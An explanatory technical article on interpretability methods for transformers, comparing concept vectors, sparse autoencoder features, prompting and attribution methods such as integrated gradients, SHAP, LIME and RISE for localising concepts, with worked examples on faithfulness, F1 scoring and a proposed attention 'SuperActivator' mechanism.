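# Faithfulness of token-level attributions for localising concepts in images and text, compared with concept vectors and prompting

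## Detecting and localising a concept in a transformer

Token-level attribution methods explain what a neural network does with its input. They score each token, a piece of the image or text, by how much it contributes to some quantity the network computes. The scores form a heatmap over the input, which researchers use to find where a concept appears, such as a boat in a photograph or sarcasm in a post. Researchers can also compare the network's activations with a "concept vector", a direction that represents the concept, or prompt the network about the concept if it can answer questions. These approaches can be compared by how often they find the concept, but a heatmap that does well on this measure does not necessarily reflect what the network relied on.

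### Tokens, embeddings and attention

The networks here are transformers, the design behind current language models and much of computer vision. Two example inputs are a photograph of a sailing boat on a lake and a post in which a student mentions the week's assignments and adds, "the only thing I got from college is a caffeine addiction".

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and square patches in an image. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer given only a sequence of patches can classify images very well if it is first trained on a large amount of data. If the boat photograph is 224 pixels square and the patches are 14 pixels wide, the model gets 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, of which perhaps 40 show the boat.

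The model then turns each token into an embedding, a list of often a thousand or more numbers. For a patch, it flattens the pixels into a list and multiplies that list by a learned matrix. After this step, the model processes patches and words in the same way. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) notes that the Vision Transformer changed only how the text architecture makes its tokens. One can therefore try the same explanation methods on photographs and essays.

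The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model, and every layer rewrites every embedding. So "the embedding of the patch at the bow" means nothing definite until one names the layer. Within a layer, tokens exchange information through attention. For each token i, the layer derives a "query" from its embedding, compares it with a "key" derived from every token j, and converts the matches into positive weights αᵢⱼ that sum to one. The new embedding is

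xᵢ′ = xᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

where hⱼ is a learned linear transformation of token j's embedding. A layer runs several such "heads" side by side, then passes each token separately through a further small network.

Attention makes concepts harder to localise because it mixes information between tokens. After a few layers, the embedding at a water patch may carry information about the boat beside it. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares concept vectors, attribution maps and prompting on the same images and texts. It takes its examples of tokens without a concept only from inputs where the concept appears nowhere, so it would not use that water patch as an example of a token without "boat".

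### Two tasks and three approaches

Detecting a concept means deciding whether it is present anywhere in an input, such as a photograph or post. Localising it means deciding for each token whether that token carries the concept.

Every heatmap has a highest point, even when the concept is absent, so a heatmap alone cannot show whether a concept is present. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror. The token scores for "animal" and "person" are both high in the same region, although there is no person in the picture. Someone who saw only the "person" map could easily conclude that there was one.

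With a concept vector, each token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the vector, which measures how far the embedding points in the concept's direction. The scores can serve directly as a heatmap. Detection requires reducing them to a single number, such as the average, the last token's score or the highest score, and comparing it with a threshold.

An attribution map estimates how much each token contributes to a target quantity that the model computes, such as the output score for the class "boat" or the overall alignment of the embeddings with the boat vector. Methods typically estimate this by altering the input or by following gradients. An attribution therefore concerns a token's effect on the target, whereas a token score is a measurement at one position. Because attention mixes tokens, a water patch could have a low "boat" score and still have a large effect on the target,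 by pushing the embeddings of the hull patches towards "boat".

Prompting is the simplest of the three methods. Goldberg and colleagues ask the model "Is the concept of c present in the following?", with the concept's name in place of c and the input attached, and count the concept as present only if the reply is "Yes". This requires no access to the model's internals and no labelled examples, while the vector-based detectors in their study need labelled data to set their thresholds. However, the reply does not show where in the input the concept appears, and the method cannot be used with models that produce no text, such as CLIP, an image model in the study that outputs embeddings.

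### Accuracy and faithfulness

Localisation accuracy is how closely a method's heatmap for a concept matches human markings, such as an outline that a person has drawn around a boat. The heatmap is faithful if the tokens it highlights are the ones that drive the model's computation.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping such questions separate. (This is Yoav Goldberg, not Cassandra Goldberg, the first author of the SuperActivator study.) They distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. Localisation accuracy is not quite the same as plausibility, but both are judged by a human standard, which for localisation is people's view of where the concept is.

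The heatmap for a class can fall mostly outside the object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a Fisher-vector classifier, which is an older kind of image classifier and not a transformer, tested on the Pascal VOC photographs. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had earlier extended an attribution method to classifiers of this kind to measure how much they depend on context. For the class "boat", almost all the heatmaps fell mainly on the water at the bottom of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues then gave the classifier a photograph of a shipwreck on dry land. It found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane". A deep neural network given the same photograph still found positive evidence in the outline of the wreck. The wreck is a single image,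 but it checks the water hypothesis against the classifier's behaviour and not just its heatmaps.

For a model like this Fisher-vector classifier, which depends on water to recognise boats, a heatmap on the water is faithful but inaccurate. If we judged heatmaps by the human outline, we would choose an accurate but unfaithful one on the boat and miss the classifier's dependence on water. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture) lists other examples, including vision models that exploit background textures and medical-imaging models that respond to hospital identifiers and scanner properties.

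Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes that the explanation shows the model's actual reasoning. They also warn against using human performance as evidence of faithfulness, and illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and do better at their task, although the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with the model's decision.

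They would rather measure faithfulness by degree than treat every imperfect explanation as worthless. An explanation simplifies, so any method will depart from the model on some inputs, and finding one such input shows little. With a graded measure, we could judge whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs.

Faithfulness also depends on what the map is meant to explain. Goldberg and colleagues explain how strongly the embeddings align with a concept, and a map can be faithful to that alignment without showing why the model would output the word "boat". If water drives the alignment, a faithful map has to show the water, even if the connection is spurious. Their description of faithful maps as identifying features that drive the alignment "rather than spurious correlations" therefore needs some care.

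### Precision, recall and F1

Comparisons with human markings mostly report a number called F1. To compute it for a heatmap, one first picks a threshold and counts every token above it as marked. Say that the boat covers 40 of the 256 patches, and that the map marks 50 patches, 30 of them on the boat. Precision is the share of marked patches that are right, 30/50 = 0.60. Recall is the share of boat patches that the map finds, 30/40 = 0.75. F1 combines them as

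F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It ignores the 196 background patches that the map correctly leaves unmarked, because counting them would give a high score on any small object to a map that marked nothing. A map that marked only the water would score zero, even if it faithfully showed what the model relied on.

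F1 values are hard to compare across concepts of different sizes. A useless map that marks all 256 patches has a recall of 1 and a precision of 40/256, so its F1 is about 0.27. If the boat filled half the picture, the same map would get 0.67, as much as the reasonable map above.

Detection scores are calculated the same way, but over whole images or texts instead of patches. Goldberg and colleagues compute F1 for each concept, then average the scores, weighting each concept by its frequency in the test set.

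### The annotated data

Their comparisons draw on eight datasets.

| Dataset | Inputs used | What the labels mark | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes | Objects, and broader categories such as "vehicle" | 29 |
| Pascal | 4,503 photographs | Objects and their parts, down to beaks and eyebrows | 83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 3,578 photographs | Materials such as wood, fabric and metal | 26 |
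| PERSUADE | 8,868 argumentative essays by US school students | Passages that serve as a counterclaim or a rebuttal | 2 |
| El Capitan | 2,232 customer reviews of an Apple operating system | Sentences on a topic such as speed or installation | 9 |
| GoEmotions (augmented) | 5,427 Reddit comments, placed in neutral text | The emotional comment | 14 |
| iSarcasm (augmented) | 1,734 samples built from sarcastic tweets and sincere rewrites | The sarcastic tweet | 1 |
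| CLEVR | 1,000 computer-generated images of one object | The object, by colour and shape | 6 |

For the photographs, the labels are masks that assign regions of the image to a concept. Pascal has masks for "boat" and "water". By those masks, the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmap would be wrong for "boat" but could be right for "water".

Text labels are coarser. In the student's post, the label covers all eleven words about college and caffeine, including "the" and "from". It is not obvious that any single word is sarcastic, since the sarcasm comes from the whole remark and what a reader knows about college. El Capitan has the same problem, because every word in a sentence about downloading is labelled "download". A method that picks out only the words that indicate the concept will have low recall on such data, and it is debatable whether that is a fault in the method.

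The original GoEmotions and iSarcasm datasets label whole comments or tweets, which is no use for localisation, so Goldberg and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write neutral text around them. For each Reddit comment, GPT-4o wrote five versions of the surrounding text and then, given a second prompt, chose the best. This creates a precise boundary between emotional and neutral text, but the same boundary also separates human writing from a language model's. A method could therefore score well on localisation by detecting only the difference in style.

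This could affect detection in iSarcasm too, because the non-sarcastic posts are GPT-4o's expansions of sincere rewrites, while each sarcastic post contains a tweet in its author's own words. Detection on GoEmotions seems safer, because a text without joy usually still contains a human comment that expresses something else. Goldberg and colleagues caution that generation may have introduced artefacts into CLEVR and iSarcasm. They treat GoEmotions as one of their six main datasets, though much the same caution applies to its construction.

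For COCO, GoEmotions, Pascal and OpenSurfaces, the study keeps only concepts with at least 100 to 300 samples, depending on the dataset, so the results on these four datasets provide little evidence about rare concepts.

With those reservations, the labels are good evidence of whether a detector agrees with people about what an input contains, and of whether a heatmap overlaps with the region people would point to, but they are not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human labels in faithfulness tests at all, because we need to interpret a model's wrong predictions as much as its right ones. For example, when the Fisher-vector classifier predicts "aeroplane" for a wreck on dry land, the prediction has a cause, but there is no aeroplane in the photograph for anyone to outline.

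## Concept vectors and the scores they give to tokens

Researchers use human labels to build concept vectors as well as to grade heatmaps. For a "boat" vector, they choose a layer of the model, run labelled photographs through it and collect the embeddings of the patches. Once they have a vector v, a token with embedding z gets the score

s = z · v = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_d v_d

where d is the length of the embedding. A negative score means that the embedding points away from the concept. Goldberg and colleagues compute these scores at six to nine depths in each model. They first normalise the embeddings at each depth and subtract the training-set mean, which removes whatever all tokens have in common.

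### Building the vector

The simplest concept vector is the average of the positive examples,

v = (1/n) Σₖ zₖ

where z₁ to zₙ are the embeddings of n boat patches. It needs positive labels only, but the average also includes anything else that boat patches share. Suppose that an embedding had just two entries, one high near water and one high for hulls, and that boat patches averaged (2, 3). With (2, 3) as the vector, a typical boat patch scores 2×2 + 3×3 = 13, and a patch of open water at (2, 0) still scores 4.

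A linear separator uses negative examples as well. One trains a linear classifier to tell boat patches from other patches, by choosing weights w that minimise

−Σₖ [yₖ log σ(w · zₖ) + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − σ(w · zₖ))]

where yₖ is 1 for a boat patch and 0 for any other, and σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights then serve as the concept vector, v = w. Goldberg and colleagues balance the positive and negative examples and leave out the constant term, so a score of zero marks the boundary between the two classes. They trace the method to TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018.

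A separator for "boat" depends on which examples the researcher chose as "not boat". If these negatives include plenty of open water, water does not help distinguish the two sets, so the vector gives weight to hulls instead. If the negatives are all indoor scenes, water does help, and the vector keeps a positive weight on it.

K-means clustering finds vectors without labels. The algorithm sorts the embeddings into k groups so that each lies close to the centre of its group, and each centre becomes a candidate vector,

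vⱼ = (1/|Cⱼ|) Σ z, summed over the embeddings z in group Cⱼ.

Goldberg and colleagues divide tokens into 1,000 groups. In a variant, they also train a linear separator to recognise the members of each group. Neither version identifies which group corresponds to "boat", so they try every candidate as a boat detector on labelled validation data and keep the one with the highest F1. The method therefore needs labels, but only for whether each input contains a boat.

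### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few active features:

z ≈ Wh = Σⱼ hⱼwⱼ

For any one token, almost all entries of h are zero. Each column wⱼ of the matrix W is the direction of one feature and can serve as a concept vector. Training an autoencoder requires no labels but takes a lot of computing power, so Goldberg and colleagues use autoencoders that others had already trained, one for CLIP at 92% of its depth and a set for the language model Gemma at 81%. They discard features that are active on nearly every input or on none, then match the rest to concepts by F1, as they did with the clusters.

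Researchers hope that each feature of a sparse autoencoder will represent one concept, whereas a single entry of an embedding (a "neuron") often responds to several unrelated ones. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. They listed the 80 neurons or features with the highest average activation for each concept, then measured how many were on every list. When the concepts were four parts of speech, the overlap in Gemma was about 38% for the model's own neurons, about 18% for an autoencoder with 16,000 features, and lower still for one with 65,000.

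A neuron could respond to two concepts at clearly different strengths, so they also compared the full distributions of activations. Their separability score is 0 when a neuron's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. On 14 categories of encyclopedia entry, the average score was 0.405 for Gemma's neurons, 0.621 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.680 for the larger one. The increase was smaller on six emotions, where the averages were 0.322, 0.431 and 0.446 respectively.

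These gains look real, but the scoring rule may inflate them a little. Any neuron whose activations all belong to one concept scores 1, which a rarely active feature can easily do. The gains are also measured against single neurons, so they do not show that an autoencoder feature separates "joy" from other emotions better than a vector built from labelled examples of joy.

### How far the scores overlap

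With a perfect concept vector, every token inside the concept would score higher than every token outside it. Goldberg and colleagues find that actual scores fall far short of this. In one comment labelled for joy, a few tokens have very high scores, but many others score no higher than tokens from texts without joy, so no single threshold could separate the comment's tokens from those in the other texts.

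They also measure the overlap across whole datasets. At each depth, they find the score that only 2% of out-of-concept tokens exceed, then measure the share of in-concept tokens that exceed it. For the materials in OpenSurfaces, with linear separators on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct (Meta's model for images and text), this share is small in the early layers, grows with depth and levels off in the middle of the network, averaging only about 0.4 at its peak.

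The difference between 40% and 2% means the scores are quite informative, but marking every patch above this threshold as wood would miss most of the wood. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that most in-concept scores are "largely indistinguishable" from the rest. This is a little strong, since a patch can score below the 98th percentile and still be well above the average.

Some of the overlap probably comes from the coarse text labels, since we should not expect words like "the" in a joyful comment to score highly. Text generally has a smaller share of well-separated tokens than images, which fits this explanation, though the study does not test it.

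Most OpenSurfaces images that contain a material have at least one token above the 98th percentile for it. Goldberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the strong scores are consistent as well as clear. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an image has many tokens. In an image without the concept, about five of 256 patches would exceed the threshold on average. Those patches may be concentrated in a few images, but a detector that flagged an image whenever any one patch exceeded the threshold would still produce many false positives.

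The study's detector therefore uses labelled validation data to set a separate threshold for each concept. The tokens that exceed it are the "SuperActivators" of the title, and detection usually works best when only the top 5–10% of in-concept tokens do so. In most inputs that contain the concept, at most about a fifth of the in-concept tokens are SuperActivators, which would be eight of the 40 boat patches in our photograph. SuperActivators are not concentrated at any relative position in the input, which is some evidence that they are not just "attention sinks", tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever their content.

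### How attention could amplify the highest scores

Goldberg and colleagues propose that attention itself pulls the highest scores away from the others. Recall that an attention head adds Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ to the embedding of token i, with weights αᵢⱼ that come from matching queries with keys. They consider a head that is "aligned" with a concept vector v of length one, which means two things:

- The match between tokens i and j is γsᵢsⱼ, so it depends only on their concept scores. In terms of the head's query and key matrices, W_QᵀW_K/√dₖ = γvvᵀ, where dₖ is the length of a query.
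- The contribution of token j is hⱼ = λsⱼv, so the head adds to embeddings only along the concept's direction. In terms of its value and output matrices, W_OW_V = λvvᵀ.

The positive constants γ and λ measure how strong the two effects are. Taking the dot product of the update with v leaves an equation in the scores alone:

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼsⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(γsᵢsⱼ) / Σₖ exp(γsᵢsₖ)

Every token's score changes by λ times a weighted average of all the scores. For a high-scoring token, this average gives more weight to other high-scoring tokens, so the average is higher and the token's score increases more.

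In an example with eight tokens, one token has a score of 3, one has a score of 1 and six have a score of 0, with γ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1.

| Token's score | Weight on the 3 | Weight on the 1 | Weight on the six 0s | Weighted average | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.131 | 0.433 | 1.440 | 3.144 |
| 1 | 0.201 | 0.135 | 0.663 | 0.740 | 1.074 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.050 |

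The gap between the top two scores grows from 2 to 2.070, or by 3.5%. The gap between the 1 and the 0s grows from 1 to 1.024, or by 2.4%.

The growth of both gaps follows from a theorem in the study. If Δ is the gap between two tokens, then after the update it is

Δ′ = (1 + λγV̄)Δ

where V̄ is the variance of the scores under the attention weights, averaged over queries between the lower token's score and the higher one's. Unless all the scores are equal, this variance is positive, so every gap grows and the tokens stay in the same order. In the example V̄ is about 1.75 for the upper gap and 1.20 for the lower, and 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 1.75 gives the growth of 3.5%.

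The upper gap grows faster because the scores are skewed, with many low values and a few high ones. A token with a score of 0 weights all eight tokens equally, so the lone 3 counts for little and the variance is 1.0. For the token with a score of 3, the weight is split almost evenly between the 3 and the 0s, which puts the variance near 2.0. A second theorem makes this general. If T(s) is the new score of a token whose old score was s, then

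T″(s) = λγ² × E[(sⱼ − mean)³]

where the expectation and the mean both use the attention weights of a token with score s. The right-hand side is positive when the weighted scores have a positive skew, and gaps then grow faster the higher up they are.

The difference between 3.5% and 2.4% is small, but it can build up over many layers. Dividing all the new scores by the same number would not remove it, because the upper gap would still be 2.02 times the lower one, up from exactly 2.

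This amplification cannot go on forever. If the scores in the example are multiplied by ten, to 30, 10 and six 0s, the tokens at 30 and 10 both place practically all their attention on the 30. Both gain 3, reaching 33 and 13, while the tokens at 0 rise to 0.5. The gap between the top two scores stays at 20, but the gap between the second score and the rest grows by 25%, from 10 to 12.5. The second score also rises from 33% of the top score to 39%. Goldberg and colleagues prove that, once attention has concentrated like this, the ratio between scores of the same sign approaches 1, and its distance from 1 shrinks by a factor of about 1 + λ per layer.

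They call this later effect equalisation, and use "SuperActivator mechanism" only for the earlier stage, in which the top scores move further ahead of the rest. They argue that real transformers have too few layers and too much interference from other components to reach equalisation. As a demonstration, they applied an artificial head 100 times to 200 artificial tokens. The upper gaps grew faster than the others at first, and then the scores evened out. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that trained models contain such a head, because this one was built to satisfy the assumptions.

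### Evidence from trained models

Goldberg and colleagues looked for such heads in CLIP, Llama and the text model Qwen3-Embedding-4B by estimating γ and λ for each head and concept. They counted a head as aligned only if both values were positive and unusually large compared with those for 5,000 random directions, and they corrected for the number of heads and depths searched. Every concept had at least one aligned head in every model tested, with a median of six and a maximum of nine. Aligned heads were most common in the early and middle layers, where the scores also separate fastest.

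This falls a little short of what the theory needs. In their summary on the DebugML site, the researchers assume at least one aligned head in each layer, but the search covered only a sample of layers, and aligned heads became less frequent towards the end of the network.

The second check was to switch off heads one after another, starting with the most aligned, and compare the effect with that of 64 random orders. It covered one depth per model, on COCO and GoEmotions only. The measure was the gap between the average score of the top 5% of tokens and that of tokens in the middle of the range. Removing the most aligned heads first shrank this gap more than removing heads in random order in 80 of 83 concept-model pairs. The three exceptions were the closely related categories "appliance", "electronic" and "TV" in CLIP.

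This is good evidence that the aligned heads contribute to the gap. The result is unsurprising, though, because the heads were chosen for adding to embeddings along the concept's direction, and the test measures scores along that direction immediately afterwards. It also does not show that the effect builds up from layer to layer, which is the theory's central claim. Testing that would require removing aligned heads at several depths and checking whether the high scores still emerged at the end.

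### What the theory leaves unexplained

The equations above describe a head whose only function is to respond to one concept. Goldberg and colleagues extend them to heads with other functions and to the rest of the layer, treating these additions as noise of limited size. A gap is then certain to grow only if it is large enough compared with the noise, and this condition is demanding. In the eight-token example, the upper gap grew by 0.070. If noise could shift each match between tokens by just 0.1, the theorem would allow an error of up to 0.074, enough to cancel the growth. Actual noise may have a much smaller effect than this worst case, but the theorem alone does not guarantee amplification in a real model.

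The theory also assumes that the scores are already skewed upwards. Reversing v leaves vvᵀ unchanged, so a head aligned with "boat" is equally aligned with the opposite direction. If the skew were negative, the same head would stretch the lowest scores instead of the highest. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain where the initial skew comes from.

The equations also don't depend on whether the concept is present. They apply equally to the dog in the car mirror, which has a high "person" score. How much the gaps between scores grow depends on the variance of the scores, so the gaps grow very little when all the scores are low. With scores of 0.3, 0.1 and six 0s, they grow by only about 0.02%. Attention of this kind can therefore widen the lead of inputs that already contain strong scores, but something earlier in the model has to put those scores on the right tokens.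 The evidence that this happens comes from testing the scores against human labels.

Sparse autoencoder features are an exception to this pattern. They detect concepts about equally well whether the threshold admits a small or a large share of in-concept tokens, so the reliable evidence does not seem to be concentrated in the highest scores. Goldberg and colleagues suggest as a plausible explanation that the training penalty removes weak activations and shrinks strong ones.

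### Objections to relying on the highest scores

DebugML sums up the advice as "Ignore the bulk, only trust the tail." Other interpretability researchers warn against this. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) studied ResNet-50, an image classifier that is not a transformer. They set its channels, the counterpart of neurons, to zero one at a time and recorded how much the accuracy and loss changed on each test image. This let them calculate how much of a channel's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

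| Images that activate the channel most | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The top 0.2% of images matter between seven and eight times as much as the average image, but someone who looked only at those 100 images would miss more than 98% of what the channel does. They might also misunderstand it. For example, one channel responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a channel by a weighted sum of concepts, such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet, fitted to its whole range of activations.

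The same problem affects studies that ask people to judge explanations. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026) that such studies are unreliable because they typically show people only the inputs with the highest activations. They propose a way to choose more informative inputs from the rest of the activation range, which cuts the number of inputs needed by a factor of about 13.

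Fereidouni and colleagues found that when they tried to remove a concept from a language model, reducing only the neuron activations typical of that concept usually worked better than switching the neurons off completely. Those activations can lie anywhere in a neuron's range, including the middle.

These findings do not contradict the SuperActivator results, because Oikarinen and Weng studied what a given unit does, while Goldberg and colleagues studied which scores reliably indicate a given concept. A very high "boat" score could be an excellent sign of a boat even if most of the direction's influence on the model's output came from ordinary scores.

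The objection matters for faithfulness because good detection does not show that the model relies mainly on the SuperActivators. The head removals cannot settle whether it does, since they measure the effect on concept scores, not on the model's answers. A test closer to Oikarinen and Weng's would suppress the concept's direction at the highest-scoring tokens, then at all the others, and compare how much the output changed.

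### Entanglement and instability

The accuracy of even the highest scores depends on the concept vector. Concept vectors are often "entangled", meaning that the vector for one concept also responds to related ones. Some entanglement is unavoidable. For example, COCO has concepts for both "bus" and "vehicle", and a good "vehicle" vector should respond to buses. Entanglement is a fault when the related concept merely tends to appear nearby, as water does with boats. Raising the threshold may not help, because a "boat" vector with a large water component can give its highest scores to water.

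Concept vectors can also give different patterns of scores at different layers, so heatmaps from two layers may disagree. Goldberg and colleagues, who cite Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2025) for this problem, choose a layer for each concept by how well the vector detects the concept on validation data. This is sensible for detection but less satisfying for explanation, because the layer where detection works best may not matter to the model's output.

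They also list the choice of examples and the random seed among the known sources of instability. Two researchers who collected different photographs of boats, or different photographs without them, would get somewhat different vectors and could mark different patches as SuperActivators. The confidence intervals on the study's detection results don't include this variation, because they were computed by resampling the test inputs with the vectors fixed.

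## How attribution methods assign a concept to tokens

A concept vector scores each token directly, whereas an attribution method divides the credit for a target quantity among the tokens. The researcher first has to choose that target.

### Choosing a target

With a classifier, the usual target is a class score. With a language model, it is usually the "logit" of a word, the raw score that determines how likely the model is to produce that word next. For concepts, Goldberg and colleagues use the average cosine similarity between the token embeddings at a chosen layer and a target vector t:

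A(x, t) = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ · t) / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖t‖)

where z₁ to zₙ are the embeddings of the n tokens in input x. Because the formula divides by the lengths of the vectors, A depends only on their directions, unlike the concept score.

The obvious choice for t is the concept vector v_c, which comes from many inputs. Goldberg and colleagues propose a vector from the input itself instead:

μ_c(x) = (1/m) Σ z, summed over the embeddings z of the m SuperActivators in x

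If eight patches of our boat exceed the "boat" threshold, μ_c(x) is the average of their embeddings. An input without SuperActivators has no μ_c(x), so the study compares the two targets only on inputs that contain the concept and have at least one SuperActivator.

The method uses μ_c(x) instead of a global concept vector because an average over many inputs can blur the evidence in any one of them. In one photograph of a person, the map for the global "person" vector gives high attributions to jars and pans, while the map for μ_c(x) concentrates on the person.

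However, the new target also changes what the map explains. The eight boat patches also share the colour of this particular hull and the light on it, so μ_c(x) includes both. If the SuperActivators are on the water, μ_c(x) represents water. Because μ_c(x) is computed from the intact image, blanking the patches used to compute it will usually reduce the similarity. This might account for some of the new target's advantage in tests that remove tokens.

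An attribution map for one target may not show which tokens matter for another. Suppose embeddings at the chosen layer have two entries, v_c points along the first, and the later layers compute the class score for "boat" from only the second. Blanking a hull patch could then greatly reduce the alignment with v_c without changing the class score. In a real model the two directions probably overlap, but we have to measure how much.

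A direction may have no effect on a particular answer even if later layers can read it. A language model computes its next word from the embedding at the last position. If no later attention head carries the boat information from the patches to that position, the information doesn't affect the answer, though it still counts fully towards A. The insertion and deletion tests in the SuperActivator study add or remove tokens in order of attribution and track A, so they cannot detect this.

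### An image with three patches

Methods can also disagree about the same target. Take an image of a dog with three patches, which show its face, its tail and the sky. Each patch has a value between 0 (blank) and 1 (fully visible), and the concept value for "dog" is

f = 1 − (1 − face)(1 − tail)

The face or the tail alone brings f to 1, and the sky has no effect. In the full image, all three patches are at 1, so f = 1.

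The simplest attribution method is leave-one-out, which blanks each patch in turn and records how far f falls. Blanking the face leaves f at 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1, so the face gets a score of zero, and so do the tail and the sky.

The plain gradient, which measures how f responds to a tiny change in each patch, does no better. For the face, it is ∂f/∂face = 1 − tail, which is zero when the tail is fully visible. By symmetry, the tail's gradient is zero when the face is fully visible. The sky's gradient is also zero.

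The gradient fails because f is saturated, meaning it has reached its maximum and is flat there. Leave-one-out fails because the face and the tail supply redundant evidence, so either can replace the other. The two problems can occur separately. If f were the smaller of 1 and 2 × face, the gradient at the full image would still be zero, but blanking the face would take f from 1 to 0. Real objects tend to be redundant. For example, a boat that covers 40 patches is still recognisable when any one of them is blanked.

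Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by starting somewhere else. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a blank image, to the real input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

From an all-zero baseline, every patch has the value α at each point on the line. The gradient for the face is 1 − α, which averages 1/2 over the line, so the face gets 1/2. The tail also gets 1/2, and the sky gets 0.

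Shapley values, which come from game theory, give the same answer. The method starts from the blank image, reveals the patches one at a time, and records how much each one adds to f. Whichever of the face and the tail is revealed first raises f from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging these contributions over all six orders gives the face and the tail 1/2 each.

In both cases the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Quite different functions can have the same attribution map, so completeness doesn't make the attributions a full account of the prediction.

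| Concept value | Integrated gradients or Shapley value for the face | Fall in f when the face alone is blank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − (1 − face)(1 − tail) | 1/2 | 0 |
| (face + tail)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| face × tail | 1/2 | 1 |

The map alone does not show whether covering the dog's face would change f. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result of this kind by Bilodeau and colleagues. A method that is both complete and linear (its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps) can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how the model responds to local changes.

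SHAP-IQ, one of the nine attribution methods in the SuperActivator study, can recover some of this information because it also estimates interactions between tokens. The interaction between the face and the tail is what they contribute jointly minus what each contributes alone. For the first function in the table, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and a negative value indicates redundancy. It is 0 for the second function and +1 for the third.

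### Masking methods

LIME, SHAP and RISE blank some of the tokens, run the model again and record the target's value. This requires many runs but no access to gradients.

LIME blanks random subsets of tokens and fits a linear model to the results:

f(m) ≈ w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 if token i is visible and 0 if it is blank. The weight wᵢ is the token's attribution. The fit gives more importance to masked inputs that are close to the original, and the attributions depend on how steeply this importance falls. If all eight versions of the dog image count equally, the weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If each blank patch reduces a version's importance to a tenth, the weights for the face and the tail fall to 1/11, because the fit then depends mostly on images where the other patch is still visible. A very local LIME therefore has the same trouble with redundancy as leave-one-out.

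SHAP estimates Shapley values. If v(S) is the target when only the tokens in the set S are visible, the exact formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

summed over every set S that does not contain token i. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. For the dog image there are only eight sets of patches to evaluate. For 256 patches there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, so in practice one samples. To compute Shapley values for a language model, *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) draws random orders up to a fixed number of model runs. Going once through an order of 256 patches takes 256 runs, plus one for the blank image. A suitably weighted version of LIME's regression also gives Shapley values, so the gap between the two methods is smaller than their descriptions suggest.

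RISE skips the regression. It averages the random masks, weighting each by the value of the target:

φᵢ = (1/Np) Σₖ f(mask k) × mᵢₖ

where N is the number of masks, p is the share of tokens that each mask keeps on average, and mᵢₖ is 1 if mask k keeps token i. With p = 1/2 and many masks, the face and the tail both score 1, but the sky scores 3/4. This is because three-quarters of the images that include the sky also include the face or the tail. RISE scores are therefore useful for ranking tokens, but a high score alone does not show that a token matters.

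Masking larger pieces takes less computation. *TokenShapley* (2025) notes that ContextCite, which fits a linear model to a language model's responses, works mainly with whole sentences because fitting one for individual tokens takes a lot of computation. Larger pieces can also help with redundancy, since blanking the entire hull has more effect than blanking one patch of it, but the resulting map cannot show which patches within the hull mattered.

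### Gradient methods

Gradients take much less computation, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every token. Each token's gradient has one value per embedding entry, so a method also has to reduce these values to one number. "Input × gradient" multiplies each entry of the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products. Integrated gradients usually does the same with the gradients it averages along a path.

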